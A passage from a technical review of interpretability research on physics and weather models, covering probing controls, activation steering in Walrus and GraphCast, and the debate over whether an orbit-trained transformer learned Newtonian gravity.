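The raw-input control matters most for flexible probes. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input. It adds that a probe's failure to find a quantity is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, since the quantity may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

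Hewitt and Liang introduced the shuffled-label control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their measure, selectivity, is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) were right at least 99.97 per cent of the time, while probes trained on shuffled labels were right about 50 per cent of the time. But the control doesn't completely isolate what the probe can learn on its own, because accuracy on random labels also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from an untrained model.

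*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews language studies in which probes recovered a great deal of information from untrained, randomised networks. A probe's score on a trained network therefore means little until researchers compare it with the score on an untrained one.

### Adding vortices to Walrus

Walrus is a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on nineteen physical scenarios that include fluids, plasmas, sound waves and astrophysical flows. It takes several recent states of a system and predicts how the system will change next. In *Physics Steering* (2025), Fear, McCabe and colleagues, several of whom had helped build Walrus, looked for directions in the model's activations that correspond to physical concepts.

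They started with shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other. The boundary between the layers may stay smooth or roll up into vortices. They found a direction for vortices in four steps:

1. They ran Walrus on simulations with and without vortices and recorded the activations after the last of its 40 blocks, just before the decoder that converts activations into physical fields.
2. They standardised the activations and averaged them within each group.
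3. They subtracted the average for smooth flow from the average for flow with vortices, which gave the concept direction.
4. They ran Walrus again and added a multiple α of this direction to the activations at every step, scaled to their size. They then restored the activations to their original length.

Subtracting the direction from a flow with two vortices gradually removed them as the strength rose to 1. This alone is weak evidence because Walrus predicts changes, so shrinking every predicted change would also keep the flow in its smooth starting state. Adding the direction to a smooth flow is a harder test, and it produced well-formed vortices at an α of about 0.4 to 0.5.

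Fear and colleagues found two more directions in the same way. One came from simulations with high and low diffusion, and adding it blurred the boundary between the fluids. The other came from the same flow sampled at two frame rates, and adding it made vortices form earlier.

They then averaged each shear-flow direction over space, to keep only its effect on the channels, and added the averaged directions to simulations of other systems.

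| System | Direction added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid heated from below | Vortex | Convection started earlier and grew larger |
| Gas with shock waves | Vortex | More and larger rotating structures, especially at the shock fronts |
| Gas with shock waves | Speed | The shock fronts moved faster |
| Reacting chemicals | Vortex | Moving spots turned into spirals |

The last result is the most surprising because the chemical system contains no flowing fluid. This result suggests that the direction corresponds to something like a spiral pattern, which may be more general than vorticity but is less physical.

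The evidence consists of images, and Fear and colleagues report no comparison with random directions of the same size. They say it is hard to define a physically plausible result when the intervention adds something that shouldn't be there. But the fluid in the shear-flow simulations is incompressible, so its velocity field must still have zero divergence, with or without vortices. Measuring the divergence would have given a numerical test.

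One result looks unphysical. When the direction kept its spatial pattern, subtracting it from a smooth flow gave the inverse of the pressure field produced by adding it. Less rotation should have flattened the pressure field. Reversed rotation doesn't explain the inversion either, because pressure is low at the centre of a vortex whichever way it spins. The spatially averaged direction did not cause this inversion, but it produced smaller and less well-formed vortices. Flows far from forming vortices needed a large α, which distorted the velocity and pressure fields.

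The experiment shows that Walrus's last block has directions that change the output in recognisable ways, and that some of them have related effects in several systems. It doesn't show that Walrus normally uses these directions to compute how a fluid moves. Each direction is a difference between two averages, so it includes everything that differs between the groups. Within each step, only the decoder comes after the intervention, so the decoder could be producing a vortex that the earlier blocks never simulated. Fear and colleagues leave open whether the change is physical or cosmetic.

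### Searching Walrus for enstrophy

In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) looked for shear-flow physics in the same model, Walrus, and had much more trouble. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from block 20, in the middle of the model. The autoencoder had 22,528 features, of which 32 could be active at each position.

There were too many features to inspect by hand, so they ranked them by their correlation with enstrophy, the squared vorticity summed over the whole flow. For each time step of a simulation, they summed each feature's activation over all positions. They then computed the rank correlation between this sum and enstrophy. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both quantities put the time steps in the same order. The highest correlation for any feature was 0.85.

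As a control, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy time series 100 times and set a threshold at the 99th percentile of the resulting correlations, which was 0.30. The paper gives both 6 and 10 per cent as the share of features that exceeded this threshold, or roughly 1,400 and 2,300 features. They conclude that a correlation with enstrophy doesn't single out the features that matter.

This control also sets the threshold too low, because shuffling the time steps destroys any trend that a feature shares with the enstrophy. In a two-dimensional flow with no driving force, viscosity makes the enstrophy fall steadily. A feature that faded at a steady rate during the simulation would get a correlation of 1 even if it had no connection with vortices. Slow changes also reduce the number of independent readings. If a simulation had only about ten, a few dozen of 22,528 unrelated features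 would reach a correlation of 0.85 by chance. A stricter test would choose the feature on one set of simulations and measure the correlation on another, after removing the trend.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also mapped where the features were active. At time step 15, the top features occupied very similar regions in two simulations with different viscosities. One feature filled one set of fluid columns, and another filled the columns between them. The resemblance disappeared at later steps. In a third simulation, even the top features formed no coherent pattern.

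The two studies are compatible. Fear and colleagues started with groups of simulations they knew were different, and they changed the last block. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald looked for individual features in a middle block without changing anything. A combination of many features could control rotation even if no single feature tracked enstrophy.

Some of the difficulty may also come from the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and tested whether four autoencoder designs could find them. All four reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The TopK design, which Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used, recovered 43 per cent, almost all of them common. A rare physical event could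 therefore have a clear representation in Walrus that the autoencoder misses.

An autoencoder can also make the opposite error and produce convincing features from activations that contain nothing learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on activations from language models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as high on a standard automatic test of interpretability as those from trained models. But the random models' features mostly responded to one or a few particular words and, unlike the trained models' features, did not become more abstract in later layers.

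### A cyclone feature in GraphCast

The weather model GraphCast represents the atmosphere with 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points on a mesh around the globe and updates them in 16 layers. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on layer 8, using 40 years of weather data. Their main autoencoder had 4,096 features, with 32 active at each point.

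The test for tropical cyclones used maps on which people had marked the storms. Each feature had its own probe, scored with F1, which combines the share of flagged points that lie in a cyclone with the share of cyclone points that the probe flags. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores close to 0 because only about one point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone. The best feature reached 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron.

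This comparison shows that GraphCast doesn't represent cyclones in a single neuron. The autoencoder's feature combines many neurons, so a probe on all 512 neurons would be a fairer comparison. A probe on the input wind and pressure would also help, because those two fields alone identify most cyclones. MacMillan and Ouellette report neither probe. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, a single neuron already scored 0.30. For blocking events, in which a stationary pattern holds the weather in place, no feature scored above 0.1.

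MacMillan and Ouellette identified many other features in GraphCast by looking at maps of them and naming what they saw, such as rainforests or dry land in the early morning. Two features appeared to follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast. This could mean that the model infers the ice from its effects on the weather. But GraphCast also receives the time of year and the location, and any feature with the right seasonal cycle near the poles would resemble sea ice. They stress that they show only a correlation. A better test would be to check whether the features also follow the ice in years when it is unusually scarce for the season.

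In the untrained-network control, features from a GraphCast with random weights also had daily and yearly rhythms because the weather data have them, so these rhythms are little evidence of what a trained network has learned. The random network's most active features mostly marked fixed regions, whereas the trained network's looked more like weather. This comparison was visual and did not include cyclone scores.

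MacMillan and Ouellette also raised or lowered the cyclone feature by up to 50 per cent at every step of forecasts of Hurricane Ida. The storm strengthened when they raised the feature and weakened when they lowered it. They checked the altered forecasts against hydrostatic balance, conservation of mass, and the balance of forces around the eye. With moderate changes, wind and pressure still matched each other about as well as before, but the largest increase produced a runaway storm. These measurements are better evidence than images, though they don't settle whether the feature encodes cyclone physics. MacMillan and Ouellette note that later layers might instead be correcting the altered activations.

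The cyclone feature also depends partly on the autoencoder. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders with different random starting values at each of GraphCast's 16 layers and tested them on 205 cyclones. At layer 8, each autoencoder had a different best feature for cyclone position, with median F1 scores from 0.35 to 0.51. The general arrangement did recur, with several features matching each storm property and a smaller group matching both position and pressure pattern.

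Up to layer 7, each layer's best feature matched the cyclone's current position at least as well as its position six hours later, the time for which GraphCast predicts. From layer 8, the best features matched the later position better. This is consistent with the forecast forming gradually across the layers.

### Features with and without physical names

A search through thousands of features needs a control for accidental matches. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, labelled GraphCast's features by comparing each feature's activity pattern with fields such as vorticity and humidity. They then shifted each pattern around the globe by 127 different angles, which kept its size, shape and latitude but broke its alignment with the weather. They labelled a feature only if the real match was clearly better than the shifted ones and the best label was clearly better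 than the second best. When no true matches existed, the procedure still labelled 2.7 per cent of features, which would be about 110 out of 4,096.

Gu and Last also rotated the weather in GraphCast's input, which put familiar patterns over the wrong parts of the globe and made this close to an out-of-distribution test. A feature that responds to weather should move with it, but six features stayed at the same mesh points at every angle. When Gu and Last removed one of these from the model, the error in its two-day forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal surface rose by 19 per cent. Removing another feature that covered a similar area had almost no effect. GraphCast's forecasts therefore depend on something that matches no known physical quantity, so a search for such quantities would miss it.

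Features with physical labels had local effects. In forecasts of seven rapidly strengthening cyclones, Gu and Last reduced either a convection feature or a vorticity feature to its normal level for calm weather. The storms' central pressure fell less than in the unmodified forecasts, by a median of 2.5 hectopascals for the convection feature and 3.0 for the vorticity feature. Reducing control features that were active equally often worldwide changed the pressure by less than 0.1 hectopascals. But inside the storms, the controls were about 2 per cent as active as the group of convection features, so there was little activity to remove.

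Amplifying the convection feature reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51 per cent when Gu and Last chose the best strength for each storm in hindsight. When they chose each storm's strength using the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hectopascals, worse than the unmodified forecast's 6.4. With the vorticity feature, the median error was 2.5 hectopascals.

### Weather maps from the middle layers

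Researchers can also look inside a weather model by converting its intermediate activations into weather maps, which removes the need to name features. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) did this for GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*. They passed the activations after each block directly to the model's own decoder, skipping the remaining blocks.

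The decoder can't use intermediate activations directly, because the same information may take a different form at each depth. Beylich and colleagues therefore trained a translator for each block, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant:

translated activations = W × activations + b

They chose W and b to make the result as close as possible to the model's final activations, and used the same W and b everywhere on the globe. Aurora and ArchesWeather change resolution between blocks, so some of their layers needed two or three translators in a row.

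Even with every block skipped, the output was a rough forecast. For most variables, GraphCast's error was 30 to 70 per cent of the error from assuming that the weather stays the same. The predicted changes in 500-hectopascal height correlated at 0.82 with the full model's. At this stage the mesh points have not exchanged information. Beylich and colleagues suggest that two successive input states, their local gradients, and the time and position are enough to predict regular patterns. In all three models, the earlier blocks mainly corrected large weather patterns, and the later blocks mainly corrected smaller ones.

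Beylich and colleagues also tested geostrophic balance by dividing the average departure from the geostrophic wind by the average geostrophic wind. In their complete forecasts, all three models seemed closer to balance than ERA5 at most heights, with ArchesWeather's ratio about 0.1 lower. But the models also had less small-scale detail, and departures from balance are concentrated at small scales. When Beylich and colleagues smoothed ERA5 to each model's effective resolution, most of the differences disappeared, so they were mostly due to resolution rather than physics.

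They then measured the balance across the layers. For patterns larger than about 1,000 kilometres, the ratio was already 0.2 or less in the earliest layers of GraphCast and Aurora. ArchesWeather started at 0.3 and reached 0.2 only in its last stage. At smaller scales, the ratio fell by about 30 per cent through each model.

The early large-scale balance is weaker evidence of learned physics than it seems. GraphCast and ArchesWeather add a predicted change to the latest input, which the raw-input control shows is already balanced at large scales. A model that predicted no change would therefore have the same balance as ERA5. The result is more informative for Aurora, which predicts the whole new state. The small-scale result is informative for all three models, because their early forecasts are less balanced and later blocks reduce the discrepancy.

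The translators could also contribute to the balance, since Beylich and colleagues trained them to imitate the final activations. Using one matrix for the whole globe limits how much a translator can add, but comparing the results with those from an untrained model would test this directly. Even a perfect translation would show only that wind and pressure can be decoded at a given layer, not that later blocks use them.

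## Did a transformer trained on planetary orbits learn gravity?

A transformer trained on planetary orbits has become a test case because three studies of nearly the same problem reached three different answers. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their transformer to predict forces and concluded that it had not learned Newton's law. In February 2026, one group reported that it could read the force from the frozen network with a linear probe. Another group found that a similar network encodes either ellipses or forces, depending on how many past positions it receives.

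### An accurate forecaster

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They left out the planets' pull on one another because it is tiny. Each system became a single sequence of 1,000 positions, covering all the bodies at intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each axis, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens. It predicts the next position by choosing a bin on each axis, much as a language model chooses the next word.

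The transformer predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not trained on. Planets move little in a week, so repeating the last position also gives a good short-term forecast. But 100 steps ahead, the transformer's mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last position.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues then tested what the network does when it has to learn something new from a few examples. If it has learned Newton's mechanics, it should prefer functions of the Newtonian state, which consists of a planet's position and velocity relative to the star, and the two masses. Their inductive bias probe tests this in four steps:

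1. Make many small synthetic datasets whose outputs depend only on the state. For the orbits they made 100 datasets of 100 examples, and each output was a weighted sum of the six numbers in the state.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
3. Take pairs of new inputs and measure how similar the copies' predictions for the two inputs are. Vafa and colleagues call this similarity extrapolative predictability.
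4. Repeat the measurement with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the results.

For the orbits, the extrapolative predictability of two inputs x and x′ was

I(x, x′) = −average over datasets D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²

where m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D. (The general definition also allows a fixed function to translate one prediction into the other.) Suppose two inputs have nearly the same state. After training on three datasets, the oracle predicts 0.2, 0.9 and −0.5 for the first input and 0.3, 0.8 and −0.5 for the second, so the mean squared difference is 0.007. If the network's copies make the same predictions for the first input but predict 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 for the second, the difference is 0.65. The copies are then treating two nearly identical states as if they were unrelated.

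The probe only checks whether the network groups inputs as the oracle does. It does not score the predictions for accuracy, because many functions of the state fit a small dataset equally well. Vafa and colleagues sorted the pairs of inputs by how similar the oracle's predictions for them were, then compared this with the similarity of the network's predictions. The two did not match, as the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

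This is evidence that the network does not readily use the Newtonian state, but we can't conclude anything specific about gravity from it, because none of the outputs was a force. A network that handled positions poorly would also fail.

### Five wrong laws of gravity

In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to output the force vector on each of the eight planets in our solar system, labelling 1 per cent of the points in each orbit. The network predicted the forces at the other points poorly, but an oracle that averaged the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar states did well.

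The planets' orbits make this a weak test of the inverse-square law, because most are close to circular and the force on a planet in such an orbit changes little. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest had size 1, and for the earth the rescaled force never falls below about 0.93. The network failed even though it mainly had to predict a force of nearly constant size pointing at the sun.

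To look for a general law, they fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in 9,000 simulated two-body systems, plus two labelled points from each of 1,000 test systems. They then took five random samples of 1,000 predictions for the test systems and ran PySR on each sample. In the formulas below, m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ is the star's.

| Sample | Formula proportional to the predicted force |
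|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it built a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one set of test systems, so if its predictions had followed a single wrong law, the search should have found roughly the same formula each time. Five unrelated formulas more likely mean that no short formula fits the predictions and that the search fitted noise. The second formula gives about 0.54 for every planet, because the planets have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass and 2.19m₁ is therefore almost zero.

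The oracle's predictions led PySR to the correct law in all five samples, but the oracle had an easier task because it received both masses. The transformer received only positions, and a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. The transformer could therefore infer the planet's mass only from the two labelled forces in each test system. The forces also vary by a factor of about two billion: 10,000 from the planets' masses, 10 from the stars' masses and about 20,000 from the squared distances. Fine-tuning minimised squared error, which depends almost entirely on the largest forces.

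A further experiment partly answers the objection about mass. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies then move noticeably, so both masses can be inferred from their motion. PySR returned m₁/e^r, which correctly makes the force weaker at greater distances but is still wrong.

They also tried o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, but the prompt did not say that these numbers were forces. The models had to predict the numbers for the remaining positions, and most of their predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems.

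### Kepler or Newton

Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. The network stores a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, for each bin. These numbers are random at the start of training, so the embeddings of two neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of two bins on opposite sides of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

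Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict position from the embeddings of the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, and got an R² of about 0.86 on each axis. For positions spread evenly over 100 AU, that means a typical error of about 11 AU, about twice Jupiter's distance from the sun. They argue that without a more accurate representation of position, the network can't compute distances reliably, let alone an inverse-square force.

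This argument is too strong, because the network's forecasts have errors much smaller than 11 AU. The network must therefore distinguish nearby bins in some other way, either in a nonlinear form or in later layers. A poor map could still worsen the results of every fine-tuning test, since even the direction to the sun depends on the planet's coordinates.

To see when a good map forms, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on points along sine waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the quality of the map followed

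1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, a model with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. In larger experiments with 7,000 bins, the gains from more data slowed, but reducing the number of bins to 128 helped a great deal.

A network that takes coordinates as numbers doesn't need to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up in the numerical version until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random errors to the past positions during training made the network less sensitive to its own errors, and it then forecast better than the version with bins at every amount of data they tried.

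They next varied the context, the number of past positions the network receives. They used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse: its two half-diameters, and a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach and whose length is the eccentricity.

| Context | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
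| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a long context leads to a Keplerian world model, which fits an ellipse and continues it, and a context of two leads to a Newtonian one. The long-context network also forecasts better. They attribute this to noise, because fitting a curve to many points averages out their errors. With errors of 0.1 in each position and a time step of 0.2, a velocity computed from two points is typically off by about 0.7 along each axis, while the planet's speed on a circular orbit of radius 1 is 1. Choosing networks by forecast accuracy would therefore favour the Keplerian one.

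The R² of 0.999 is weaker evidence for a Newtonian mechanism than it seems. By Newton's update rule, the acceleration is approximately (xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₋₁)/Δt², where x is the planet's position. On a circular orbit of radius 1 with a time step of 0.2, this formula gives an acceleration of 0.997, compared with the exact value of 1. A network that receives two positions and accurately predicts the third has little to compute besides the acceleration. If its activations contain all three positions, a linear probe can combine them into the acceleration, however the network made its prediction.

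This may not explain the whole result. On the most elongated orbits in the data, the formula gives about 19 at the closest approach, where the true acceleration is 100. But the star's mass was the same in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Probing an untrained network would show how well a probe can approximate such a function when the network has learned nothing. The ellipse parameters are ambiguous evidence too. A planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse when the star's mass is fixed, so a network that computes forces could also encode the ellipse.

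Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that a Keplerian network still has a valid world model. People can predict where a thrown ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and several models can fit the same observations equally well. Liu expects training on more varied tasks to favour Newton's mechanics, because continuing a curve works for planets but not for chaotic systems.

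This defence works for undisturbed orbits, but the two models would make different predictions if a planet's speed suddenly changed. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would handle unfamiliar situations better. None of the groups reports testing its transformer on such a change.

### Reading the force from the frozen network

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit-trained network had learned about the force and that fine-tuning destroyed what it had learned. The paper's method, PhyIP, keeps the network frozen, fits one linear probe for all time steps, tests the probe on out-of-distribution systems, and then runs symbolic regression on the probe's output. The paper applies PhyIP to a replication of the orbital experiment and compares it with other methods on 50 test sets.

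| Method | Correlation with force | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network (PhyIP) | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| Small neural network as the probe | 0.88 | 22.5 |
| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5 |

The comparison with raw positions shows that the force is much easier to read from the network than from its input. Internò and colleagues chose the best layer, the tenth of twelve blocks, by its score on the same test sets, which probably inflates the 0.91 a little. They did not include an untrained network in the comparison.

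A correlation of 0.91 is too low to identify an inverse-square law. If planets lie in all directions from the star, at distances spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, the components of a 1/r force and a 1/r² force correlate at 0.94. A network that encoded a 1/r force could therefore score higher than 0.91.

The formulas don't settle the question either. The best one is 0.1/r² plus a residual term made of sines. Internò and colleagues treat the first term as the recovered law and the residual as noise. But at a distance of 5, the first term is 0.004, so even a small residual would be larger than it. The first term also leaves out the star's mass, although the true force is proportional to it. A simpler candidate from the same search, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes the force grow with distance.

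On the real solar system, the frozen probe did well for most planets. Its correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its predictions for Uranus had the right pattern but were off by about 70 per cent in size. The fully fine-tuned network had a correlation of about −0.9 for Jupiter, so it predicted a force pointing away from the sun.

### What fine-tuning changed

Internò and colleagues compared the network before and after fine-tuning. The weights changed by less than 2 per cent in the early blocks and by about 10 per cent in the deeper blocks, where the activations lost most of their similarity to the originals. Among the neurons that changed most, the highest correlation with the planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15, while the highest correlation with mass stayed the same.

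They attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data. Every example had a star of exactly one solar mass, and most of the forces were nearly the same size. A network can fit such data without representing distance, so fine-tuning need not preserve that representation. The rescaling of the forces makes this plausible, because predicting an arrow of constant length requires only its direction. But a drop of 0.15 is far from the erasure that Internò and colleagues describe. The explanation also doesn't account for why the network kept its encoding of mass, which was just as useless for this task.

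Narrow data cannot explain the five wrong laws, which Vafa and colleagues obtained after fine-tuning on about 9,000 systems with stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. The datasets for the inductive bias probe also came from many systems, although each dataset had only 100 examples.

The comparison with PhyIP is also confounded. Internò and colleagues fitted their probe to 10,000 trajectories from the same varied distribution as the original training data, but they fine-tuned the whole network on the narrow solar-system data. The gap between 0.91 and 0.05 therefore combines the effects of changing the network and using worse data. Fine-tuning on the probe's 10,000 trajectories would separate the two.

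### The supernova that fine-tuning seemed to solve

Their fluid experiments come closer to such a comparison because every method was trained on simulations from the same distribution. They trained four types of network to predict the next state in three simulations: a turbulent layer of gas that cools by radiation, the outer layers of a red supergiant star, and a supernova. They then tried to recover the total internal energy (heat energy) of the gas.

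| Simulation | Error of a linear probe on the raw inputs (%) | Error of PhyIP (%) | Error after full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent layer | 58.5 | 36.9 | 41.2 |
| Red supergiant | 88.2 | 18.2 | 21.1 |
| Supernova | 142.1 | 140.4 | 18.3 |

In the first two simulations, full fine-tuning was only slightly worse than the frozen probe. Either fine-tuning preserved the relevant information or the network relearned it from the labels. Either way, the near-total failure on the orbits looks more like a result of narrow data than of fine-tuning itself.

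All four networks forecast the supernova poorly, and the frozen probe found almost nothing related to the energy. Fine-tuning still reduced the error to 18.3 per cent, although the result varied widely between test cases. The network must have learned most of the answer during fine-tuning, so success after fine-tuning is poor evidence of what a network had learned beforehand. This objection does not directly affect Vafa and colleagues' conclusion about orbits, because they base it on a failure. A useful control is to fine-tune an untrained network on the same labels. Vafa and colleagues did this for a board game and a simple grid, but they don't report it for orbits.

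The energy formulas are less impressive than they look. In the turbulent layer, PySR found that the energy density is 1.48 times the pressure, close to the true ratio of 1.5. But pressure is one of the network's inputs, so a probe could get this formula from any network that keeps its input. The raw-input probe did badly because it had a separate weight for each of four fields at every grid point, 65,536 in all, while PhyIP's probe used the same weights at every point. With shared weights, a raw-input probe could give the current energy using only a weight of 1.5 on the pressure.

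For the red supergiant, the formula was 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where P is the pressure, ρ the density and v the speed towards or away from the star's centre. Internò and colleagues call the second term a valid correction for kinetic energy because it has the right units. But their search heavily penalised formulas with wrong units, so having the right units doesn't confirm that the term is valid. The term is close to the kinetic energy of the radial motion, ½ρv², which is not part of the internal energy. The probe may be using the motion as a proxy for something correlated with it.

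### Stored information and easy learning

Fine-tuning measures what a network readily learns from a particular dataset, while a probe measures what its activations already contain in a readable form, so the two can disagree without either being wrong. When fine-tuning starts, the new output layer has random weights, and its errors cause large, arbitrary changes to the layers below. These changes can damage useful information before the output layer has learned to use it. The failure of fine-tuning still matters to someone who wants to predict forces from a few labels, whatever the frozen network contains, but fitting a linear layer to the tenth block's activations might work better than training the whole network.

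A derivation by Internò and colleagues strengthens the objection by Vafa and colleagues that a successful probe leaves the mechanism open. They prove, under certain assumptions, that a linear probe for the change in a physical quantity can achieve a mean squared error of at most

C₁ε + C₂K² × Var(x) + a small term for the time step

Here ε is the network's forecast error, K measures how far the quantity is from being a linear function of the state, Var(x) is the spread of the states, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. They use the bound to explain why physics can be read from accurate networks. But an accurate network that continues ellipses would satisfy the bound as well as one that computes forces, because the bound doesn't depend on how a network makes its forecasts. The proof also assumes that the network adds a predicted change to the current state, whereas the orbit-trained transformer predicts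 bins.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) constructed a case in which probes completely miss a model's failure. They simulated a cart that has to swing up and balance a pole. Their model stored the true state of the cart and pole, but they added noise to the rule that predicts the next state. Probes still read the state perfectly at every noise level, while a controller that planned with the model performed worse as the noise increased. A frozen probe for position or speed can therefore score perfectly on a model with the wrong law of motion. A probe for force is a more demanding test, but it still doesn't show that the network uses the force to predict the planet's motion.

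Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to either of the February papers.

### A partial replication

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (November 2026), Christou, Kar and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with a nearly identical transformer and the same number of bins, but trained it on 100,000 orbits instead of 10 million systems. They then fine-tuned the whole network to predict the forces on the eight planets, at two time intervals, with 25 labelled points per orbit. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular.

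| Training before the force test | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Predicting positions only | 0.34 |
| Predicting positions and forces | 0.28 |
| Predicting positions and angular momentum | 0.36 |
| Predicting positions relative to the star | 0.37 |
| The same, with an added objective for changes over time | 0.54 |

The added objective trains the network to predict how its activations for a body change as the body moves. It gave the best average direction, but these results come from one training run per method.

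The second row is a check on the fine-tuning test. A network already trained to predict forces should have had an advantage, but it did slightly worse than one that had not been. The test may therefore fail to detect knowledge of forces even when a network has it. Or the network may never have learned forces in a way that carried over to these orbits. The stars in its training data had at most about a hundredth of the sun's mass, while the test used a star of one solar mass. The test by Vafa and colleagues did not have this problem, because their training data included stars of that mass.

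Christou and colleagues also fitted linear probes for acceleration to four frozen networks that used relative coordinates. The probes almost completely failed, with errors about 99 per cent of the error from always predicting zero acceleration and mean cosines of about 0.2. Internò and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.91. Christou's networks used different coordinates and trained on about a hundredth as many systems, so the failure doesn't refute the earlier result, but it shows that a network of this size and type doesn't always encode the force in a form that a linear probe can read.

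Training on angular momentum improved the forecasts much more than the force directions. Averaged over three training runs, the mean squared error in position fell from 1.08 to 0.14 square AU, although one very poor run accounts for most of the 1.08. The force cosine rose only from 0.34 to 0.36.

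## Does the computation use the quantity it encodes?

A probe can find a force in a network's activations, as PhyIP did with the orbit-trained transformer, without showing that the network uses it. Researchers test whether the network uses it by altering the activations, as Fear and colleagues did in Walrus. If the law is known, they can also calculate how much the output should change.

### How activation patching works

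The standard method is activation patching, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate with a language model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record the activations of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the recorded ones.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

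If it does, the component matters for recalling the location. A physical quantity often lies along a direction that combines many units, so researchers may want to patch only that direction. If v is a vector of length 1 along it, then

patched activations = B's activations + (p_A − p_B) × v

where p_A and p_B measure how far the activations from inputs A and B extend along v. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was for B.

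In units where a pendulum's length and the strength of gravity are both 1, its angular acceleration is −sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical. Suppose a network stores this acceleration along v and predicts the state 0.02 time units ahead. If the acceleration is −0.5 in A and −0.1 in B, the patch should lower the predicted angular velocity by 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.008. A change of a different size or sign would be evidence that the network doesn't use the acceleration according to Newton's law.

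### Overwriting the energy of a pendulum

Liao and Cao applied this method to conserved quantities. They trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next angle and angular velocity from the current ones, and then tested whether it uses energy:

1. They fitted a linear probe for energy to a hidden layer and took the direction of the probe's weights.
2. They picked two states, a target and a donor, and overwrote the target's activations along that direction with the donor's.
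3. They ran the rest of the network for one step and recorded how much the output changed.
4. They repeated this for many pairs and correlated the change in output with the difference in energy between donor and target.

They call the result the transfer correlation. It is 1 if the output rises linearly with the donor's energy and 0 if the two have no linear relation. As controls, they repeated the test with a random direction and with a probe fitted to shuffled energies. They used a single step so that forecast errors could not accumulate and affect the result.

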